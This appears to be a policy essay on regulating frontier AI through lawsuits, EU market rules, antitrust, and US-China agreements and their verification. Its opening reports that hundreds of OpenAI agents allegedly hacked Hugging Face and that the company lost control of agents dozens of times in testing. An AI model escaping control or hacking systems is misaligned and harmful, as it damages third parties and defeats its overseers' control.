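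The most important test so far is California's case against OpenAI, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on 16 November 2026. The case is about the July attack on Hugging Face, in which some 700 OpenAI agents allegedly took part over two and a half days. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and, under a general unfair competition law, of misleading the public about safety. OpenAI says he is singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found, the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

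The fines could be tiny. Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so if the court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI bodies he names, they would owe $400,000 in total. The court could count many more violations if it treated each misleading statement as a separate one. But Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from unlawful ones. Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless an outside party oversees it, according to *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* in Tom's Hardware. Such an order would restrict OpenAI far more than SB 53 does.

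Four private groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, are trying the same approach. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they seek an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX. They will find it harder than Bonta to get a court to hear their case, because this law generally requires private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property.

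Most lawsuits come too late to prevent the harm. But the Hugging Face case followed a fairly small accident, so a court could order changes before a larger one. Victims may also struggle to prove which model harmed them, or that more testing would have prevented the harm.

Congress can protect an industry from lawsuits to help it grow. In 1957, when officials feared losing the nuclear power race to the Soviet Union, the Price-Anderson Act limited total liability for a reactor accident to $560 million, of which the government promised to pay up to $500 million. Companies had been reluctant to build reactors without this protection. AI companies could make a similar argument for limiting their liability today.

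Secrecy can also defeat a claim. After an Air Force bomber crashed in 1948, the widows of three civilian engineers sued the government and asked for the accident report. The Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold it in 1953 because it might reveal military secrets. When the families read the report decades later, they found evidence of poor maintenance and little about secret equipment. In 1988 the Court also held that military contractors are often not liable for a faulty design if the government approved precise specifications and knew of the dangers. People harmed by a military AI system could face both obstacles.

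### Europe's terms of entry

Foreign governments can also sue AI companies. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). But a government with a large market can do more by setting conditions that companies must meet to sell there.

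The European Union has used this power more than anyone else, even though it has delayed some of its AI rules. Under its AI Act, it can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. CSIS found that the EU's rules cover more models than any American state law and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

Companies sometimes apply European rules everywhere, which the law professor Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels effect". An invented example shows when this makes sense. Suppose a company earns $1 billion a year in Europe, and complying there costs $100 million. It could make a separate version for Europe, at an extra cost of $200 million, or follow the European rule worldwide:

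- **Worldwide compliance costs an extra $150 million.** The company follows the rule everywhere, because this is cheaper than making two versions.
- **Worldwide compliance costs an extra $300 million.** The company makes a separate European version, and people elsewhere get no benefit.
- **Europe brings in only $200 million.** The company leaves, since even the cheaper option costs $250 million.

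European rules on how companies train models are the most likely to affect models elsewhere, because training a second frontier model just for Europe would be extremely expensive. A published safety report also helps readers everywhere. Release rules are easier to confine to Europe, since a company can launch later there or switch off a feature. In 2024 Meta withheld some new models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Italy's privacy regulator had more success in 2023, when it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy but restored it about four weeks later, after adding age checks and clearer information about how it used personal data.

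Europe's bargaining power with AI companies may shrink as AI becomes more useful. European businesses would lose more if a company left the market, while a company short of chips could sell the computing capacity that had served Europe to customers elsewhere. Europe also has little power over a model that a company uses only for its own research.

A company can also ask its home government to fight the rules. This works best when the government wants the same thing and has something to threaten with. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on technology companies two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. That August he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered unfair to American companies. Competition with China can therefore weaken rules in countries that play little part in it.

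### Coalitions of middle-sized powers

Countries that cannot resist this pressure alone might do better together. In a speech at Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to combine in several fields, including AI. If Canada, Britain, Japan, South Korea and the EU all required the same safety tests, a company that refused them would lose a much larger market. The US government would also find it harder to win exceptions from one country at a time.

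Some middle powers also make things that frontier developers depend on. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. If these countries supplied only buyers that followed safety rules, they could influence training itself, including the training of models that are used only inside the company that develops them.

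So far these countries have used this power mainly to help the United States. The Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, under American pressure. Using the same power against American companies would be far more dangerous for countries that rely on the United States for defence. ASML's machines also contain American technology, which gives the US government legal power over where they go. Each member of a coalition would also be tempted to leave in return for new data centres or a better trade deal.

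Shared tests are a more realistic start than an embargo. Canada, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the EU already belong to an international network of government AI testing bodies, founded in 2024. The United States is also a member, and the network has no binding powers. But its members could agree to accept one another's test results and require them for entry to their markets.

### When companies agree to slow down

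If all the leading companies slowed down together, none would lose its place to another. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 asked the US government to help make this possible, and in September several company leaders backed a slower pace. American antitrust law is a serious obstacle because it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back products.

A good motive may not make an industry agreement legal. An engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding prevented cheap and dangerous construction. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978, holding that an industry cannot justify such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is unsafe.

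Courts have reason to be suspicious of safety agreements between competitors. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of a years-long agreement not to compete in developing pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting it. They had presented their arrangement as cooperation on a public problem, but the government said it delayed cleaner cars. AI companies could likewise use a safety agreement to put off expensive safeguards or keep prices high.

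On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for an AI slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

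The subscribers will need evidence that the companies agreed to something, since rivals can legally say similar things in public. Competitors can also legally lobby together for a new law, even one that would restrict competition. It is therefore much safer for the companies to ask Congress to slow everyone down than to promise one another to wait.

Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, for its *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Justice Department could, for example, say in advance that it would not sue companies for sharing incident reports or agreeing on a common test. That would probably be enough for most technical safety work. But it would not protect a promise to delay new models, because private plaintiffs could still sue for three times their losses.

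In 1984, when American companies feared Japanese rivals, Congress relaxed antitrust law by reducing the damages they could owe over joint research projects that they reported to the government. Congress could give joint safety research more protection for the same reason. An exemption for a joint slowdown would be harder to justify, because the slowdown would hold back American companies but not Chinese ones. Congress could limit the exemption to agreements that officials had approved and published, which would make it harder for companies to abuse. But the decision to allow a slowdown would then return to an administration that wants American companies to win.

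## Agreements between rival governments

People will always object that a law slowing only American companies helps Chinese companies. An agreement that slowed both countries' companies would remove that objection. Some people therefore think that governments must limit their competition with each other before they can regulate AI properly at home, or at least do both at the same time.

### Agreement first or agreement last

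In *Want AI Regulation?*, Laiq argues that a deal between the United States and China should come first. She compares today's race to a nuclear build-up in which private laboratories around the world compete to make bombs without any rules.

In *Kenneth Rogoff warns that the quest for AI dominance is driving governments*, Rogoff, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, points to China's success at catching up. He argues that if China can copy or steal every American breakthrough, a permanent race makes AI more dangerous without giving either country a secure lead. He thinks lasting safety will need some international cooperation, as it did with nuclear weapons in the Cold War. But he wants governments to regulate without waiting for that cooperation, because they can correct an overly strict rule more easily than a disaster.

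The campaign group PauseAI wants an international pause in AI development under a treaty that China also signs, according to a passage from its website reprinted by Astral Codex Ten. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, drafted such a treaty in November 2025. It would forbid training runs of more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law, and require monitoring of every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen of these chips cost around half a million dollars, so inspectors would have to monitor many universities and small companies too.

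Amodei wants the United States to first set rules for its own companies and protect its lead with tighter chip controls, then bargain with China from that position. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in May 2026 that the two countries could set up a safety protocol only because the United States was ahead, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*. But a country has little reason to sign a deal that keeps it behind. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai wants safety exchanges to be mutual, and warns that China would not accept a system of checks that the United States designed alone.

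Whether a government should regulate before reaching an agreement with its rivals depends on the rule. It can require cheap measures, such as tests and incident reports, without waiting for them. But it probably won't keep limits on training for long if it fears a rival that has none. A government also needs some rules of its own before it can carry out an agreement. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds, leaders who endorse cooperation will get "a channel rather than a process".

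### Why many people expect a deal to fail

Thorbecke (2026) writes in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that most people assume cooperation with Beijing on frontier AI risks is impossible. After the May summit, Semafor found that even supporters of dialogue were wary of trusting China, while others thought talking could backfire. The disagreement did not follow party lines.

One earlier deal gives the sceptics some support. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies. Security firms saw fewer Chinese break-ins for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of violating the deal. Hackers can hide who employs them, so the United States could not easily prove a violation, and the deal set no penalty for one.

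Governments that distrust each other can still reach agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other deeply in 1987, when they agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each could check the other's compliance because American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory and Soviet inspectors lived outside an American one. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile.

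A more serious objection is that the prize is too large to share. Trump said in November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd 2026, in *Bessent*). "SI" is short for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. A government that believes this may break an agreement it would otherwise want to keep.

### How a long contest can keep rules strict

In the earlier example, each government got 625 if both had strict rules and 400 if both had lax ones. If only one had lax rules, it got 1,025. In a single round, both chose lax rules. Suppose they choose again every year, and each promises to keep strict rules as long as the other does, but to switch permanently to lax rules if the other cheats.

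Cheating now brings a government an extra 400 this year, but costs it 225 in every later year, the difference between 625 and 400. How much those losses matter depends on *w*, the weight the government puts on next year's payoff compared with this year's. If *w* is 1, next year counts as much as this one, and if *w* is 0, it counts for nothing. The later losses add up to 225 × *w* / (1 − *w*), so strict rules hold when

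225 × *w* / (1 − *w*) ≥ 400, or *w* ≥ 0.64

A government that values a benefit next year at 90% of the same benefit this year would lose 2,025 by cheating, about five times what it would gain. Each government keeps its rules strict because the other can respond to cheating, not because either has become kinder or more trusting.

The calculation changes if the other side is slow to notice. A government that can cheat for two years before its rival responds gains 400 twice, and its losses start a year later. Strict rules then hold only if *w* × *w* is at least 0.64, which makes *w* at least 0.8. Longer delays require still more patience:

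| Years of cheating before the rival responds | Lowest weight at which strict rules hold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.96 |

An elected government that may lose office within four years could easily fall short of the lower figures in this table.

The weight also depends on the chance that the contest will continue into next year. Suppose a government would value next year at 90% of this year, but thinks there is a 30% chance that one side will win for good before then, whatever it does. Its weight falls to 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63, and the agreement fails even if both sides detect cheating within a year.

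The prospect of a decisive win does more damage to an agreement if cheating makes that win more likely. Take a government with a weight of 0.9, for which keeping the agreement forever is worth 6,250. If one year of cheating gives it a 10% chance of winning outright, it will cheat whenever winning is worth more than 19,850, about three times the value of keeping the agreement. The threat of lax rules in later years doesn't deter a government that expects to have no rival by then. Each side also knows that the other may be thinking this way, which gives it another reason to cheat first.

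An agreement on AI needs inspectors who can find a breach before the side that cheated benefits from it. If the American lead is six to 12 months, inspectors who take two years to notice a secret training run would find it too late.

### Rules that depend on the rival's rules

A government can offer cooperation without a treaty by writing a conditional rule into its own law. Congress could, for example, require developers to wait 90 days before using a much stronger model for research, but only while China enforces a matching wait. In the worked example, if the US rule lapsed as soon as China dropped its own, China would get 625 by keeping its rule and 400 by dropping it. It could not get the 1,025 that makes cheating attractive. Bessent has complained that the Chinese won't pause, and with this law the United States would be offering to pause if they do.

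The United States has used a law like this before. In 1992 Congress banned American nuclear tests after September 1996 unless another country tested a weapon after that date. This condition is easy to check because earthquake sensors around the world can detect all but the smallest underground explosions. A conditional rule also permits a government to respond without requiring it to. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, which ended the legal ban, but the United States did not test in response.

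Conditions can also give governments an excuse to do less. The European Union promised to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 20% by 2020, and by 30% if other rich countries made comparable efforts. It decided they had not and kept the target at 20%.

Somebody has to decide whether the rival has complied. If the president decides, and wants to drop the rule, he or she might treat any rumour about a Chinese data centre as proof of a violation. Congress could require a published finding from the intelligence agencies, and then a vote, before the rule lapses. This would slow the response, and the rival might exploit that, but a delay of a few weeks matters much less than a delay of a year.

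The penalty should also be temporary. If inspectors raised a false alarm in 5% of years, permanent punishment would end an honest agreement after 20 years on average. With a weight of 0.9, three years of lax rules are enough to make cheating unprofitable, and the two governments can then return to strict rules.

### The Montreal Protocol

A treaty can also make it expensive for countries not to join. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Members had to stop buying CFCs, and later some products containing them, from countries that had not joined. Poorer countries got extra time and, from 1990, money from a common fund. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined, and CFC production has almost stopped.

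A trade penalty can stop a country from abandoning strict rules when its rival is also strict. If a lax country in the worked example loses 450 in trade whenever its rival is strict, being lax alone brings 575 instead of 1,025, which is less than the 625 from joint strictness. But if both countries are lax, neither punishes the other, and the first to become strict would fall from 400 to 100, so neither wants to go first even though both would be better off if both were strict.

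The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that deplete the ozone layer, took effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of those chemicals. A country could therefore ratify early without bearing the cost of the limits alone. Similarly, an AI treaty could take effect only once the United States and China had both joined, or once its members controlled a given share of the world's advanced chips.

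CFCs were an easier problem than AI, though, partly because nobody thought that having the most of them would let a country dominate the world. American officials also calculated that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States even if no other country did so, mainly by preventing skin cancer. DuPont, the largest producer, expected to sell the substitutes.

Trade penalties would work best against third countries. If the United States and China agreed on rules, they could refuse to sell chips to or do business with any country that let developers move there to escape them. They would have less leverage over each other, because the United States already restricts chip sales to China, and China can restrict rare earth exports in return.

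Some producers evaded even the Montreal Protocol's ban on CFCs. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. Detection took six years, although CFCs mix into air that anyone can sample. Violations of an AI agreement would probably be harder to detect, because a secret training run leaves no such trace in the atmosphere.

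### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans countries from developing, producing or storing germ weapons. It has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist at Biopreparat, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force. In the repeated game, a government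 that could cheat for 17 years would keep its promise only if it put a weight of about 0.97 or more on the future.

President Nixon gave up American germ weapons in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, but some Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating on it, as their own government was. The convention did not provide for inspections, so a country that complied had no way to prove it.

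Members of the Biological Weapons Convention later negotiated an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. The Bush administration argued that inspectors would miss real violations while exposing American biodefence work and drug companies' secrets. AI companies could similarly object that an inspector who can see everything inside a data centre might steal the model.

AI is easier to inspect than biological weapons in one respect. A small laboratory can grow anthrax, but training a frontier model takes an enormous number of specialised chips, which only a few factories can make.

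### Checking chips and data centres

Governments can already do some of the work of checking whether a rival is keeping an agreement. Satellite images can show large data centres under construction, along with their power lines and cooling equipment. Sales records show where many of the chips went, though smuggling leaves gaps. Neither source shows what the chips are being used for.

Software can help confirm where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer within five milliseconds proves the chip is no more than 750 kilometres away. Nvidia had built optional location software for some of its chips by the end of 2025. Astral Codex Ten points out that chip-tracking technology would help monitor an international pause and make smuggling harder, so a government that only wants to beat its rivals has a reason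 to support the technology.

In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what chips are used for. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model weights it was working on, and developers would keep records of how they trained their models. Inspectors would take a random sample of chips and compare the fingerprints with the records. If a secret training run used 2% of the chips in a country, a sample of 200 would include at least one of them 98% of the time.

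That figure assumes that the inspectors know about every chip and that nobody has tampered with the fingerprints. Chips that a country makes itself or smuggles in might never appear on the list. In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues therefore recommended several layers of checks and identified six largely independent methods, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. A cheating country would have to defeat all the layers in use, but much of the equipment still needs to be developed and tested against a government determined to break it.

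How well an agreement can be checked depends on what it covers:

- **Tests before release** are the easiest to check. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so American testers can download them and repeat the tests. Chinese testers would need special access to closed American models.
- **Limits on large training runs** look feasible if inspectors can count chips and enter data centres. They become harder to enforce as developers learn to train good models with less computing power.
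- **Limits on using a model for research** are much harder to check, because the same chips can serve customers in the morning and run AI experiments in the afternoon. Inspectors would have to find out what the model was working on without learning the company's secrets.

Governments could therefore start with shared tests while engineers work on the equipment for the other two. If governments wait for a crisis before paying for that work, they may want a training limit years before anyone can verify compliance with it.

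### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The US and Chinese governments first held talks on AI risks in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Formal talks on AI risks then stopped for two years, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

The US and China resumed talks on AI after Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that Bessent promised a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Bessent ranked this among the summit's three main achievements, but the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers Boeing aircraft, beef and poultry and does not mention AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed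 on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026).

Chinese experts had modest hopes for what China and the United States could agree on about AI. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping framework unrealistic and preferred narrow subjects, such as methods for testing models and warnings about AI incidents. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to turn the two countries' 2024 promise to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons into detailed rules, and to extend it to other nuclear powers. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said the two countries should check their brakes before setting off.

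Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to begin. In July, Quartz (2026) reported that nobody had settled who would attend or what they would discuss, and that China wanted technical rather than political exchanges. The first session took place during trade negotiations between 20 and 23 September. Neither Bessent nor Vice Premier He Lifeng runs an agency that tests AI models. They set up the dialogue as the heads of their countries' trade teams, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

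Xi then visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the White House both announced that the two sides had agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House also said they had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), though Xinhua kept calling it AI.

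The channel for reporting AI incidents could be useful even between governments that refuse to slow down AI development. If OpenAI's runaway agents had broken into a Chinese power company instead of Hugging Face, Beijing might have mistaken the break-in for an American attack. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a light but formal system for notifying the other side and sharing information. Without a definition of a reportable incident and a deadline for reporting it, either government could stay silent about an embarrassing accident and still claim to have complied with the agreement.

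Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. No written statement from the meeting includes this promise, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained which actions count as major or, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, how anyone would monitor the promise. Compliance would also be very hard to verify, because an outsider cannot see whether an officer considered a machine's advice or simply approved it.

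Bessent said the promise had "nothing to do with competition". Consistent with this, the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before the meeting, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value. In Shenzhen he had also rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

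By late November, the two governments had agreed to talk, to warn each other about some accidents and to keep humans in command of major military actions. They had not agreed on any duty for AI companies. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, criticises China for not publishing clear aims of its own and fears that competition between the two countries will overshadow the talks.

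Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, which is a plausible next step. The two governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Abiri proposes that they discuss what developers must do before they release a model. China already requires an assessment before release, but the American review is voluntary. An American president who promised Xi that every frontier model would pass a safety test would therefore need Congress to pass a law to keep that promise.
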